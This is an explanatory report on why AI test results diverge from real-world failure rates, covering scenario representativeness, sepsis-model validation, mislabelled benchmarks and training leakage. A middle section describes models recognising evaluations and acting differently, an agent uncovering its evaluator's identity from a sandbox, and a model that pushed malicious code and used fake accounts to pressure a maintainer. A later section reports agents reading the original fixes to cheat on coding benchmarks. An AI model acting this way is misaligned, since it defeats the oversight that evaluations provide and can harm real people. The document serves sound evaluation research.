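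Together, the two scores imply that the failures were concentrated on particular questions. If every try had failed independently about 3% of the time, a run of 16 correct answers would have occurred only about 60% of the time, but it occurred 86% of the time. Allowing the top model, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra, four tries at a question raised its success rate only from 97.8% to 97.9%, so nearly all its failures were repeatable. Asking such a question again would not have helped the user, but a tester who found one could reproduce the fault.

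People are not good at guessing which questions models will find hard. Human volunteers did best on the vision questions and worst on mathematics and procedures, while the models did the reverse. Across 19 narrower subjects, the ones that people found easier tended to be harder for models. A tester who collects "hard cases" by intuition may therefore collect the wrong ones. Kelly and colleagues avoided this by choosing questions that the models had answered incorrectly.

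### Comparing a test set with real use

Developers often assert that their data are representative without measuring whether they are. In *Uncertainty-Aware Measurement of Scenario Suite Representativeness for Autonomous Systems*, Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Khastgir and colleagues (2025) propose a numerical measure of representativeness, along with a range that reflects how limited our knowledge of real use is.

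They begin by choosing the factors that matter and dividing each into levels. Their example has two levels each for weather, road type, time of day, traffic and speed, which makes 2⁵ = 32 slices. The share *t*ⱼ of test scenarios in each slice is a simple count. The share *u*ⱼ in real use has to be estimated, so the assessor first states an expected share *e*ⱼ for each slice, based on traffic surveys, weather records or expert opinion, and decides how many observations that expectation is worth. Call this number *s*. If *k*ⱼ of *n* observed cases from real use then fall in slice *j*, the estimate becomes

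*u*ⱼ = (*s* × *e*ⱼ + *k*ⱼ) / (*s* + *n*).

With few observations the expectation dominates, and with many the counts do. Hardly anyone can defend a single value of *s*, so Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues try a range, from 5 to 20. For each value they compute the *total variation distance* between the test scenarios and real use:

D = ½ Σ |*t*ⱼ − *u*ⱼ|.

D is the share of test cases that would have to move to other slices for the two mixes to match. It is 0 if they match and 1 if they have no slice in common.

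D can be converted into a limit on the error in a failure rate, provided that the system fails equally often within each slice in the test and in use. The worst that can happen is that the whole share D belongs in the slice with the highest failure rate, and the test put it in the slice with the lowest. Hence

|U − P| ≤ D × (highest slice rate − lowest slice rate).

In the day and night example, 10% of the test cases and 40% of the customer's cases are at night, so D = 0.3. The day and night failure rates differ by 4.9 percentage points, and 0.3 × 4.9 = 1.47 points, which is the gap between the test's overall failure rate of 0.59% and the customer's 2.06%. No value of D is good enough for every purpose, because the same D has no effect on the overall failure rate of a system that fails equally often in all conditions but a large effect on that of a system that fails much more often at night.

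In the example of Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues, D is between 0.001 and 0.005, and they call the suite of 1,600 scenarios highly representative. That is surprising, because they had deliberately overloaded it with bad weather, darkness and city streets. From the factors they give, the suite differs from their expected shares of real use by about 0.11, more than 20 times their highest result. They appear to have got the low values by using the suite's own counts as the "observed" counts from real use. The published distances grow almost exactly in proportion to *s*/(*s* + 1,600), which is what the formula gives when *k*ⱼ comes from the suite. If so, the match is built in, and the example illustrates the arithmetic without testing the method. They leave for future work the underlying danger that test scenarios and estimates of real use often come from the same limited data.

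Wiesbrock builds a model of real use for obstacle detection on driverless trains, then draws the test cases from it. An engineer first lists everything that can appear along a railway, such as track, signals, weather, roads and vehicles, with the properties of each. Track, for instance, consists of segments with a length, a curvature and a direction, and the engineer divides lengths and curvatures into ranges. Each combination of choices for these properties is called a slice.

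The engineer then assigns probabilities to the combinations of conditions. Nobody could write down a probability for every combination, so the engineer specifies only how often each condition occurs overall and how conditions influence each other. Sharp curves, for example, are rarer on high-speed lines than on regional ones. An algorithm calculates the remaining probabilities. The engineer keeps dividing slices until the system's failure rate is likely to be the same for all the cases within each slice, then draws test cases at random according to the probabilities, or uses the probabilities to reweight old results. The usual formulas for sample size give the number of cases needed.

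The estimated failure rate depends heavily on the description of how conditions influence each other. Suppose that 10% of a train's running is at night and 5% is in fog, and that the detector fails 40% of the time in fog at night and never otherwise. If fog and darkness are independent, they coincide in 0.5% of use and the failure rate is 0.2%. With the same overall frequencies of night and fog, the rate is 2% if all the fog comes at night and zero if none of it does.

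Wiesbrock concedes that engineers can hardly ever divide the slices finely enough systematically, but argues that any approximation of real use is better than none. In Wiesbrock's earlier experiments, even rough models of use gave better results than tests that combined conditions without regard to frequency. This is a fair defence when estimating overall accuracy, but a weaker one for rare failures, where the result can depend on one poorly known combination, as with the fog.

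Both methods need facts about real use that are hard to get. Before release there is no use to observe. Public statistics usually describe one condition at a time, so an engineer can look up how often it rains and how much traffic there is at night, but seldom how often a cyclist without lights crosses a wet road. Measuring the frequency of a 1-in-10,000 condition to within 20% by direct observation takes nearly a million independent observations. For language models there is no equivalent of a weather archive, and the companies that run them hold most of the records of what people ask. Use also changes in response to the system, because people bring more work to a tool that did well on their last task.

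### New hospitals, and failure rates that change within a slice

Reweighting assumes that a night-time case in use is as hard as a night-time case in the test. If the failure rate in slice *j* is *f*ⱼ in the test population but *f*′ⱼ in use, the population difference has two parts:

U − P = Σ (*u*ⱼ − *t*ⱼ)*f*ⱼ + Σ *u*ⱼ(*f*′ⱼ − *f*ⱼ).

Better weights remove the first sum, which comes from the mix of slices, but no choice of weights will remove the second, which comes from changes within slices. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (Hodge, Paterson and Habli, 2025) describes *covariate shift*, in which the inputs change but the right answer for any given input stays the same, as when a model trained on daytime images has to work at night. The causes it lists include worn camera mountings and blurred lenses, neither of which would be revealed by a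 slice called "clear, daytime".

In medicine, researchers look for such changes through *external validation*, testing a model in places that supplied none of its development data. The best-known case concerns a model that warns doctors when a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Epic, a company that sells hospital record systems, built the model from about 405,000 patient encounters at three health systems, and hundreds of American hospitals used it. In 2021, Wong, Otles and colleagues published a test of the model on 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan.

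The Michigan researchers mainly measured the chance that the model gives a higher score to a randomly chosen patient with sepsis than to one without. Guessing would score 0.5. Epic had reported 0.76 to 0.83, but the researchers found 0.63. At the alert level they examined, the model missed 1,709 of the 2,552 patients with sepsis, or 67%. It still raised an alert in 6,971 hospital stays, and the patient had sepsis in only about 12% of them.

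The difference between hospitals does not explain the whole fall. Epic and the Michigan researchers also defined sepsis differently, so part of the fall comes from the scoring difference, P − S. A hospital deciding whether to rely on the alerts would want to know the causes, but it could act on the result without knowing them.

Even if the model behaved the same way everywhere, its alerts would be correct more often on wards where sepsis is more common. In Michigan it raised an alert for 33% of patients with sepsis and 17% of those without. At those rates, about one alert in 26 would be correct on a ward where 2% of patients develop sepsis, compared with about one in three in an intensive care unit where 20% do. A validation that reports only one average therefore gives little indication of how reliable alerts will be for a particular ward's patients. Results can be broken down by age, sex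 or ethnic group only if the hospital recorded those details.

Results from other fields are more encouraging. When Recht and colleagues collected new images using the same procedure as the original ImageNet test set, accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but the models that had done better on the old images generally did better on the new ones too. A buyer could therefore have used the old test to choose between two models, but it would have given a safety engineer too low a failure rate for the new images.

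### Models that recognise a test

Unlike a camera model, a language model is trained on a great deal of text about how people evaluate AI, and it may detect that it is being tested and behave differently. Suppose a model classifies its situation as a test in 90% of test cases and 10% of real ones. It never misbehaves when it classifies the situation as a test, and it misbehaves 1% of the time otherwise. The test will then measure a misbehavior rate of 0.1%, but the rate in use will be 0.9%.

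In general, let *a* be the share of test cases that the model takes for a test and *b* the share of real cases. Let *h* be its rate of misbehaviour when it thinks it is in a test, and *r* the rate when it thinks the situation is real. The rate in use exceeds the rate in the test by

(*a* − *b*)(*r* − *h*).

A test set can match real use in topic, length and wording and still mislead, because a model may respond differently when it believes it is being tested. If two inputs were identical in every detail, the model's responses could differ only by chance, but inputs that look alike to a tester may differ in a file name, a date or a network address. The model's belief divides the test cases into slices, but the tester cannot reliably tell which slice a case belongs to and so cannot reweight the results to match real use.

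Agents, language models that carry out tasks on a computer, can search for such clues. In April 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported an experiment in which it placed an open-source agent in a sandbox, a sealed-off computing environment. Despite countermeasures, the agent worked out AISI's name and a human operator's identity, and reconstructed a timeline of some of the institute's research.

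Evaluators have also begun to measure whether models recognise tests. AISI researchers gave four models the role of coding assistant in an AI laboratory to see whether they would sabotage safety research, and found no confirmed case of it. Two of the models, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, could tell evaluations from real use. The Opus version made fewer unprompted remarks about being tested than Sonnet 4.5 did, but because it could still make the distinction, a tester could not conclude from those remarks alone that it was less aware of being tested.

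An incident in July 2026 showed that the confusion can also run the other way. In a cybersecurity exercise, AISI had told Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. The model had access to the real internet, and the evaluators had switched off the safeguards against hacking. According to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), the model took actions that went beyond the exercise and affected real people or organisations in 9 of 43 runs. In the worst case, according to AISI (2026), it submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer into accepting the code. No harm resulted.

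In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, AISI's October analysis, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) replayed the situation in simulations. The model often reasoned, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were part of the simulation. But it also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people, which suggests that the attacks were not just an innocent mistake about whether anyone real was involved.

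These results are evidence against dismissing what happens in a simulation. If the model attacks about as often whether it thinks the situation is real or simulated, then *h* and *r* are nearly equal, so the gap in the formula is close to zero and the test result carries over to real use. It is uncertain whether the two rates are that close, because the replays were also simulations and the model's answer to a direct question may not match what it assumed while attacking. Still, Järviniemi and colleagues recommend that evaluators treat bad behaviour as important evidence even when the model's reasoning mentions a simulation. They found similar but weaker results in models from other companies.

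Good behaviour is harder to interpret. Newer Claude models attacked less often in the replays and more often said they were being tested. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) reports that AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether better training or awareness of the test explains the improvement. Better training would lower *r*, the attack rate when the model thinks the situation is real, and greater awareness would raise *a*. Either would lower the measured rate, so the attack count cannot show which explanation is right.

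### Cases from real use, and watching the system after release

The most direct remedy is to take test cases from real use. In June 2026, AISI released a benchmark that tests whether AI systems disclose what they are when asked. It is based on how real users ask the question, in five languages and in both text and speech. Such cases have realistic wording and give a model fewer clues that it is being tested. However, they come from past users, and somebody still has to decide the right answers. The method works less well for agents. A tester can replay a user's first request exactly, but once the agent does something the original agent did not, the tester has to simulate how websites and people would have responded, which again gives the model clues that it is being tested.

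Developers can also run a model in *shadow mode*, where it processes real inputs but its outputs have no effect. Herd and colleagues propose using this mode to collect evidence separately for each slice. In a computer simulation of 5,000 cases, their estimates settled close to the true failure rates and remained appropriately uncertain for rare conditions. They have not yet shown this on vehicles in traffic. Their approach also depends on sorting cases into the right slices. When they deliberately labelled some clear daytime results as fog, the detector appeared to perform better in fog. A few wrong labels were enough to cause this because there were only 22 genuine fog cases.

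After release, an operator can keep counting how often each condition occurs. This requires no reference answers, so updating the weights *u*ⱼ takes comparatively little work. If the share of night driving rises from 10% to 40%, the operator can recalculate the failure rate the same day. Failures are much harder to count, because a car that overlooks a pedestrian has no record of the pedestrian unless another sensor detected them or a person saw them.

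Software can also raise an alarm when an input looks unlike the training data. Hodge and colleagues give the example of a car developed for Europe that encounters a Chinese traffic sign, which is outside its operational design domain. The alarm lets the car slow down or hand over control, which limits the harm from untested conditions even if nobody knows the failure rate there. But the software can miss inputs it should flag, or flag inputs it should accept, as when SMIRK's safety cage rejected the construction worker.

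A silent trial in a hospital may take little time. At Michigan's rate of sepsis, 1,000 stays would include about 70 patients with the condition, enough to estimate the share the model detects to within about 11 percentage points. The hospital in the study had that many stays in under two weeks. Doctors would then have to determine which patients had sepsis, but the trial would expose a model that misses two thirds of them before anyone relied on its alerts.

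## Wrong reference answers and faulty scoring in test sets

The doctors who check a silent trial of a sepsis model will sometimes misdiagnose a patient, and each misdiagnosis becomes a wrong reference answer. Such mistakes and faulty scoring rules make up the scoring difference, P − S, in the gap equation. In 2026, several teams regraded well-known test sets and found that errors in the tests had caused many of the recorded model failures.

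### How a few wrong answers distort a score

Take a task with two possible answers, such as "sepsis" and "no sepsis". Let *a* be the model's true accuracy and *e* the share of reference answers that are wrong, and suppose that the model's mistakes have nothing to do with the mistakes in the reference answers. The model gets credit when it and the reference answer are both right, which has probability *a*(1 − *e*). It also gets credit when both are wrong, because with only two options two wrong answers must agree. That has probability (1 − *a*)*e*, so the measured accuracy is

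*a*(1 − *e*) + (1 − *a*)*e*.

For a model that is right 99% of the time and a test with 3% wrong reference answers, this gives

0.99 × 0.97 + 0.01 × 0.03 = 96.06%.

The recorded failure rate is 3.94%. In about three quarters of those failures (2.97 percentage points), the model was right and the reference answer was wrong.

| True accuracy | Measured accuracy, 3% wrong reference answers | Share of recorded failures that are the test's own |
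|---|---|---|
| 80% | 78.2% | 11% |
| 90% | 87.6% | 22% |
| 99% | 96.1% | 75% |
| 99.9% | 96.9% | 97% |

The problem grows as models improve because they fail less often, while the test still marks about 3% of correct answers as failures. If a model's true failure rate falls tenfold, from 1% to 0.1%, the recorded rate falls only from 3.94% to 3.09%. Safety claims are affected most. Supporting a claim of at most 1 failure in 1,000 takes 3,000 cases without a failure, but this test would record about 90 failures in that many cases even for a perfect system.

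Anyone who knows *e* can turn the formula round:

*a* = (measured accuracy − *e*) / (1 − 2*e*).

However, the result is very sensitive to *e*. If the measured accuracy is 96.06%, the calculated true failure rate is 2.0% when an estimated 2% of reference answers are wrong, and 0.5% when the estimate is 3.5%.

The formula also fails if the model tends to make the same mistakes as the people who wrote the reference answers. Let *c* be the share of wrongly answered test cases on which the model gives that same wrong answer. These cases count as successes when they are failures, and the remaining 1 − *c* count as failures when they are successes. The measured accuracy therefore exceeds the true accuracy by

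*ec* − *e*(1 − *c*) = *e*(2*c* − 1),

which is positive whenever *c* is above one half. If the same staff label the training and test images and mark every scooter rider as a pedestrian, *c* may be close to 1. A model that is wrong about every scooter rider could then score 100%.

*Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (Land and Bikel, 2026) examined reward models, which score other models' answers so that developers can train on the scores. On questions whose reference answers appeared to be wrong, one reward model agreed with the wrong answer 78% of the time, compared with 38% for its peers. On a two-answer test where 3% of the reference answers are wrong, those rates would raise that model's score by 1.7 points and lower its peers' scores by 0.7. It seems that either benchmark material had reached the model's training data or its developers had tuned it too closely to the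 benchmarks, but its answers alone are not enough to tell which.

### OpenAI's audit of SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench, released in 2023, is a set of programming tasks taken from real bug reports in 12 public Python projects. A model receives the report and the code from before the repair, and has to fix the bug. Hidden tests, mostly written by the original developers for their own repair, then check the model's changes. These tests take the place of a reference answer, and they can reject valid repairs or accept faulty ones.

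According to OpenAI's *Introducing SWE-bench Verified* (2024), the company wanted a more reliable version of SWE-bench partly to track risk, because its safety framework uses software engineering ability to judge how far a model could act on its own. Three engineers reviewed each of the 1,699 tasks. *Multi-step SWE* (2026) reports that they flagged 38.3% of the tasks for vague descriptions and 61.1% for tests that might reject valid solutions. The 500 tasks that remained became SWE-bench Verified.

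By early 2026, the best score on SWE-bench Verified had risen only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months, and OpenAI wanted to know whether the models or the test caused the remaining failures. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports that at least six experienced engineers reviewed each of the 138 tasks that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 runs. Another team rechecked every fault they reported. In 82 of the tasks (59.4%), the faults were bad enough to make the task extremely difficult or impossible for anyone.

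In 49 of the 82 tasks, the tests required details of the original repair. One set of tests imports a function called "get_annotation", a name that appears nowhere in the bug report, so a valid repair that uses another name fails at once. In 26 more, the tests checked for things the description did not require. For example, one original repair fixed three bugs, and the tests cover all three, but the task describes only one. The other seven tasks had various faults.

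OpenAI also found signs of leakage. Its GPT-5.2 model solved 31 tasks that the company had judged almost impossible. One of these needs a new parameter called "edit_only", which the task description doesn't explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included a fact from the project's release notes, that the parameter had been added around version 4.1. Thirty-one tasks are worth 6.2 points on this benchmark, slightly more than the best score rose over the previous six months.

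To look for leakage more widely, OpenAI had GPT-5 question GPT-5.2-Chat, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the original repair or the exact wording of the description for some tasks. Gemini did so from a task's identifier alone, and Opus quoted a programmer's comment word for word. Because GPT-5 had access to the solutions, a second model checked that it had not revealed too much. The examples show that the models had seen some of the tasks, but not how many. OpenAI stopped reporting scores on SWE-bench Verified and recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro.

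If the 82 flawed tasks were truly impossible and all the others were sound, the highest honest score would be

(500 − 82) / 500 = 83.6%.

The best score in the audit was already close to that. *SLR-Eval* (2026) reports that the best score had reached 97%, or 485 of 500 tasks, by September 2026, so the model with that score must have passed at least 67 of the 82.

Agents can evidently solve some flawed tasks. In *Spec-Test Coverage Gap*, Aggarwal and Hu (2026) used two language models to judge which of the 500 tasks in SWE-bench Verified have tests that are too strict, and flagged 117. The 30 best public entries solved an average of 31% of the flagged tasks and 88% of the rest. An agent that passes a flagged task has guessed the detail missing from the task description, inferred it from the surrounding code or remembered it from training. Inferring it is a real skill, which programmers use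 when they join a project with unwritten conventions, but the score doesn't distinguish inference from memory.

OpenAI's audit started from failures, so it was unlikely to find tests that let faulty repairs pass. In *SWE-ABS*, Yu, Cao and colleagues (2026) looked for these lenient tests by writing stronger ones, including some designed to catch plausible but wrong repairs. About one in five of the repairs credited to the top 30 agents turned out to be wrong, and the leading score fell from 78.8% to 62.2%. The benchmark was therefore understating agents' performance on some tasks and overstating it on others.

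### How did a model score 80.3% on SWE-Bench Pro?

SWE-Bench Pro has 731 public tasks, and the best score on them rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. In July 2026, OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reported a second audit. An automatic filter checked the tasks, the tests and the models' attempts, and flagged 286 tasks. AI agents then investigated each flagged task by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decision. Separately, five engineers reviewed each flagged task. The agents and the researcher judged 200 tasks to be broken, while the engineers judged 249 to be broken. Their judgements about the type of fault overlapped in 74% of cases.

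The reviewers found tests that were too strict and task descriptions that left out requirements or were misleading. In one task, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken*, the instructions called for a single space but the hidden test required two. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken and withdrew the recommendation it had made five months earlier.

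A score of 80.3%, or 587 tasks, is possible even when 30% of the tasks are broken, partly because some of the broken tasks have tests that are too lenient and therefore easy to pass.

| | Agents and researcher | Engineers |
|---|---|---|
| Broken tasks | 200 | 249 |
| Highest score from sound tasks alone | 72.6% | 65.9% |
| Broken tasks whose main fault is leniency | 30 | 69 |
| Highest score with those included | 76.7% | 75.4% |
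| Other broken tasks needed to reach 80.3% | at least 26 | at least 36 |

Lenient tests account for more than half of the gap on either count. A more realistic calculation allows for the model failing some sound and lenient tasks too. If it solved 95% of them, it would have to pass about a third of the other broken tasks to reach 80.3%. That is close to the 31% that Aggarwal and Hu found for flagged tasks in SWE-bench Verified, so the mixture of guesswork, inference and memory seen on that older benchmark would be enough to produce the score without wholesale cheating.

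Some agents did cheat on SWE-Bench Pro, though. Each task's files included the project's full history, which contained the original fix. In an audit by the company Datacurve, reported in VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard*, Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 read the fix there in more than 12% of the runs examined. The 80.3% belongs to a later model, Claude Fable 5, according to the news aggregator PulseAugur, so those rates may not apply to it. On a different set of 200 security tasks, the security company Endor Labs confirmed 38 cases of cheating by Fable 5, nearly all of them involving published fixes it had memorized in training. OpenAI had found less leakage in SWE-Bench Pro than in the older benchmark, and no model reproduced a complete fix word for word.

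Guesswork becomes a weaker explanation as scores rise. The *SWE-bench Pro* page of the score tracker LLM Reference lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 93.0% in November 2026. Even if the model solved every sound and lenient task, it must have passed about 70% of the others. Either the auditors called too many tasks broken, or the newest models are very good at working out or remembering what a hidden test requires. To find out which, Aggarwal and Hu propose asking models for the missing details with and without access to the code, and comparing models released at different times.

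### Physics problems re-marked by physicists

In *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), professors and graduate researchers, mostly at Yale, re-marked six physics benchmarks and sorted 308 apparent errors by cause. The question or the reference answer was at fault in 194 cases, and the marking program had rejected a correct answer in 95. The other 19, or 6%, were mistakes by the model. One marking program gave no credit for a rope tension of *P*/(3√6) because the reference answer was written as √6*P*/18, which is equal to it. A question about magnetism didn't specify which of two conventions to use, and they give energies that differ by a factor of four.

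| Benchmark | Questions before and after | GPT-5.6-Sol before | GPT-5.6-Sol after |
|---|---|---|---|
| PHYBench | 100, 87 | 26.5% | 90.2% |
| HLE-Physics | 202, 116 | 47.3% | 78.7% |
| CMT-Benchmark | 50, 49 | 61.0% | 87.2% |
| CritPt | 70, 54 | 32.3% | 87.5% |

Some of these rises are better evidence than others. For HLE-Physics, the physicists checked only questions that GPT-5.6-Sol had failed on every attempt in earlier runs, and removed the 86 flawed ones. The model averaged 95.5 right answers out of 202 before the correction and about 91 out of 116 afterwards, so the whole rise comes from the smaller number of questions. The removed questions were defective, but nobody looked for defects in the questions that the model had passed. CMT-Benchmark, on the theory of solids and liquids, gives a cleaner comparison because the physicists checked all 50 questions, whatever the model had answered.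 They repaired 29, dropped one and used the same marking method before and after, and the score still rose by 26 points.

The physicists did not have CritPt's official reference answers and derived their own. GPT-5.6-Sol scored 82.6% with the original wording on the 56 questions for which they had suitable experts, so most of the rise there came from the change in marking. Faulty marking can also reverse a ranking. On PHYBench, GPT-5.6-Sol was last of three models before the correction and first after it, though the corrected scores were within three points of each other.

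### ImageNet, and why wrong answers collect among hard cases

Developers still compare image classifiers on the 50,000 validation images of ImageNet. Each image has one label, chosen from 1,000 classes and assigned by 2012. Volkov, Kisel and colleagues (2026), in *Doomed to Re-Annotate, Forever*, labelled all the images again and found that about 12% of the original labels were wrong, a third of the images showed objects from more than one class, and 3.8% showed nothing from any class.

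Correcting 12% of the test labels raised accuracy by up to 1.2% for conventional models trained on labelled images and by 5–6% for language models that accept images. If the models' mistakes had been unrelated to those in the labels, the score of a 90%-accurate model would have risen by about 11 points. The most likely reason for the conventional models' small gain is that they had learned the labellers' habits from ImageNet's training images, so mistakes they shared with the labellers had been marked correct.

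Developers often respond to high scores by building a harder test from the cases that current models get wrong. This also collects the test's errors, because a model keeps "failing" a case whose reference answer is wrong. Guo (2026), in *Hard or Mislabeled?*, measured the effect with 66 classifiers. Let π be the share of wrong labels in the whole collection, *f* the share of images that every classifier gets wrong, and *k* the share of wrongly labelled images that every classifier gets wrong. The share of wrong labels in the harder test is then

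π*k*/*f*.

In ImageNet, π was 11.1%, *f* was 3.8%, and *k* works out at about 21%, which means that 61% of the "hardest" images were mislabelled. Another 26% had correct labels but showed several objects. Only 11% showed a single object with the right label that none of the classifiers recognised, which is the kind of image the builder of a hard test wants.

Test sets derived from ImageNet differ in how many of their labels are wrong. ImageNet-Hard keeps images that a particular model misclassified in 324 different crops, and 32% of those taken from ImageNet have no correct label. Correcting these labels changed the best model's accuracy by only about one point and moved top-ten models by up to two places in the ranking. ImageNet-A also began with images a model had misclassified, but people then picked out clear pictures of single objects, and its label error rate is about 10%, no higher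 than ImageNet's. Similarly, in chip design, *RTL-BenchMT* (2026) reports that many of the test cases language models constantly fail contain faults that explain the failures. A safety team that collects difficult fog and night scenes by looking for a model's failures should therefore expect more wrong reference answers among them than in ordinary footage.

### Hidden capabilities and hidden failures

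Tests that are too strict can hide a dangerous capability. Suppose a developer plans to add safeguards once a model can solve 70% of a set of hacking tasks. The model can solve 90%, but a quarter of the tasks have tests that reject every valid solution. It scores 0.75 × 90% = 67.5%, and the developer releases it without the safeguards. This is a practical worry, since OpenAI says results like those on its coding benchmarks inform its decisions about safety and release.

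Tests that are too lenient can pass an unsafe system. If a model gives dangerous instructions in reply to 2% of requests, and the scoring program catches only half of those replies, the recorded rate is 1%. A coding agent could likewise pass a test of repairing security flaws while leaving them open. *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse*, an anonymous audit of 100 random SWE-Bench Pro tasks, found that leniency was the most common fault. It also found a test that required a mistake. The original developers had accidentally made "is not one of" behave like "is one of", and the benchmark used a version of their tests from before they noticed the error.

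The cautious way to treat a doubtful case depends on the claim. Kläs and colleagues treat every wrong reference answer in their stop-sign example as a possible hidden failure, which suits a claim that a system is reliable. For a claim that a model lacks a dangerous ability, the cautious assumption is that it could solve every broken task. A model that passed 292 of SWE-Bench Pro's 731 tasks would have an official score of 40%. If all 292 were among the 531 tasks that the agents and the researcher considered sound, it would have solved 55% of those. If it could also solve the 200 broken tasks, its true ability would be 67%.

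Safety tests may be more faulty than programming tests. Wang, Bianchi and colleagues (2026), in *Automated Benchmark Auditing for AI Agents and Large Language Models*, used an AI agent to audit 34,285 tasks from 168 benchmarks. The agent reported major faults in 25.7% of tasks overall, with rates of 13.2% in mathematics, 41.5% in medicine and 42.2% in safety and alignment. About half of the faults in the safety and alignment group were in the scoring, which often relies on another language model's judgement. These percentages depend on the agent's accuracy, which Wang and colleagues checked on programming and science tasks whose faults experts had already listed.

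### Finding and repairing bad test items

The oldest remedy is to have several people check each case. If three reviewers each make mistakes on 10% of cases, independently, the majority will be wrong on only 2.8%, but reviewers are seldom that independent. Volkov and colleagues note that majority voting removes random errors but leaves the biases that reviewers share. Three engineers examined every task in SWE-bench Verified, and at least 82 flawed tasks still got through. Two projects separately relabelled all of ImageNet's validation images by hand, and they agree on whether the original label is right for only 86% of images. In an earlier trial on difficult images, when trained annotators and the language model GPT-4o disagreed, the annotators accepted or adopted the model's answer about half the time.

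Statistical flagging uses the pattern of many models' answers to find suspicious questions. Land and Bikel apply item response theory, which test designers developed for human examinations. For each question, it fits a curve for the chance that a model of ability θ agrees with the reference answer:

*c* + (*d* − *c*) / (1 + e^(−*a*(θ − *b*))).

Here *b* is the question's difficulty, *a* is its power to separate strong models from weak ones, *c* is the floor set by guessing, and *d* is the ceiling for a very strong model. (These letters are unrelated to those in the marking formulas, and e is the base of natural logarithms.) Stronger models agree with the reference answer more often when the question is sound, so a ceiling of 1 fits well. If the reference answer is wrong, they agree with it less often, and a ceiling of 0 fits better. Land and Bikel rank questions by how much better a ceiling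 of 0 fits than a ceiling of 1.

A test of the method covered seven benchmarks and used answers from 114 models. Of the 200 most suspicious questions, 95% had wrong reference answers. Of all 874 questions the method flagged, 81% had a wrong reference answer or no single best answer, compared with 3% of the unflagged ones. But 3% of the more than 18,000 unflagged questions is about 550, so the method found only a little over half of the bad questions. These comparisons relied on another language model, rather than people, to identify wrong reference answers. If all the strong models make the same error, the method may flag a correct reference answer and the checking model may also label it wrong.

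In an AI-assisted audit, a model reads each question and can explain what is wrong with it. On 206 tasks whose status was already clear, Aggarwal and Hu's two AI judges caught 89% of the tasks with over-strict tests and wrongly flagged 4% of the sound ones. Among the tasks from SWE-Bench Pro, they caught only 78% of those with over-strict tests. The judges flagged 35% of all public SWE-Bench Pro tasks, and correcting for the 78% catch rate and the 4% false-positive rate would put the true share with over-strict tests at about 42%. But the 4% rate comes from unusually clear sound tasks in the older benchmark. If the judges wrongly flagged 20% of ordinary sound tasks, the true share would be about 26%.

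Other AI auditors do less well. Wang and colleagues' agent found 14 of the 21 faults that a benchmark's maintainers had independently repaired, and 58% of its findings matched those repairs. Some of its other findings were real faults that the maintainers had missed. For benchmarks of formal mathematical proof, *Faults in Our Formal Benchmarking* (2026) reports that language models caught most errors but raised many false alarms, so experts still have to check what they flag. Guo's two AI judges instead flagged too few errors in an image benchmark, finding wrong labels in 4% of ImageNet-A where a person found them in 10%.

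Repairing a faulty test can introduce a new fault. Aggarwal and Hu had a language model loosen the over-strict tests, and 61% of 2,186 rejected code changes then passed. When the model loosened tests that neither judge had flagged, 29% of rejected changes passed, and a closer look suggested that many of these were incomplete. One loosened test would accept a plainly wrong file path if it contained the program's name. Aggarwal and Hu therefore treat the resulting gains of 33 to 60 tasks for each leading entry as upper limits.

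Auditors also have to check some of the passes. Suppose a model makes 100 mistakes in 10,000 cases, and each is scored as a pass because it matches a wrong reference answer. Another 200 reference answers are wrong on cases the model got right, so those cases are scored as failures. An auditor who reviews only the failures will correct all 200 and raise the score from 98% to 100%, although the true accuracy is 99%. Checking a random 1,000 of the passes against fresh reference answers would find about ten of the mistakes.

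## Test material that was seen in training

New reference answers will not expose every undeserved pass, because a model can get a case right by having memorized it in training. This leakage is the S − E term in the gap equation. Test material can reach a model by several routes, some of which inflate a score even when no test case enters the training data.

### Routes from the test to the model

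The simplest way for test material to enter training data is as an exact copy. The makers of the language model Olmo 3 publish its training data, so outsiders can search it. In *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026) found at least 49.5% of the test puzzles from ZebraLogic, a logic benchmark, in one of the data sets for the model's later training. The Olmo team has since corrected the error.

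Exams and standard forms reuse material, which creates copies and near-copies. *Multimodal Language Models Benchmarked Against the NRC Reactor Operator Licensing Examination* (2026) describes a model trained on question banks for operators of American nuclear reactors. Of the 700 exam questions used to test it, 573 matched questions in those banks. The developers removed the matches before training; otherwise the training data would have included matches for 82% of the test questions.

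Randomly splitting related records also undermines a test, because it can put near-copies of training records in the test set. Suppose a team films 100 drives and puts a random 20% of all the frames in the test set. The chance that the frames just before and after a test frame are both in the test set too is 0.2 × 0.2 = 4%. The other 96% of test frames have a near-copy in the training data, recorded a fraction of a second earlier or later. X-rays of one patient can likewise end up in both sets, and the model may then recognise the patient's metal hip instead of the disease.

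Language models also learn published solutions from the web, as some did with SWE-bench Verified. Deleting the original questions from the training text does not prevent this. According to *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026), paraphrases, fragments of solutions, discussions and text generated by other models may remain.

A clue that gives away the answer, like the letter printed on some of the X-rays in the fracture example, can also raise a test score. This error is part of the population difference, U − P, because no test case appeared in the training data.

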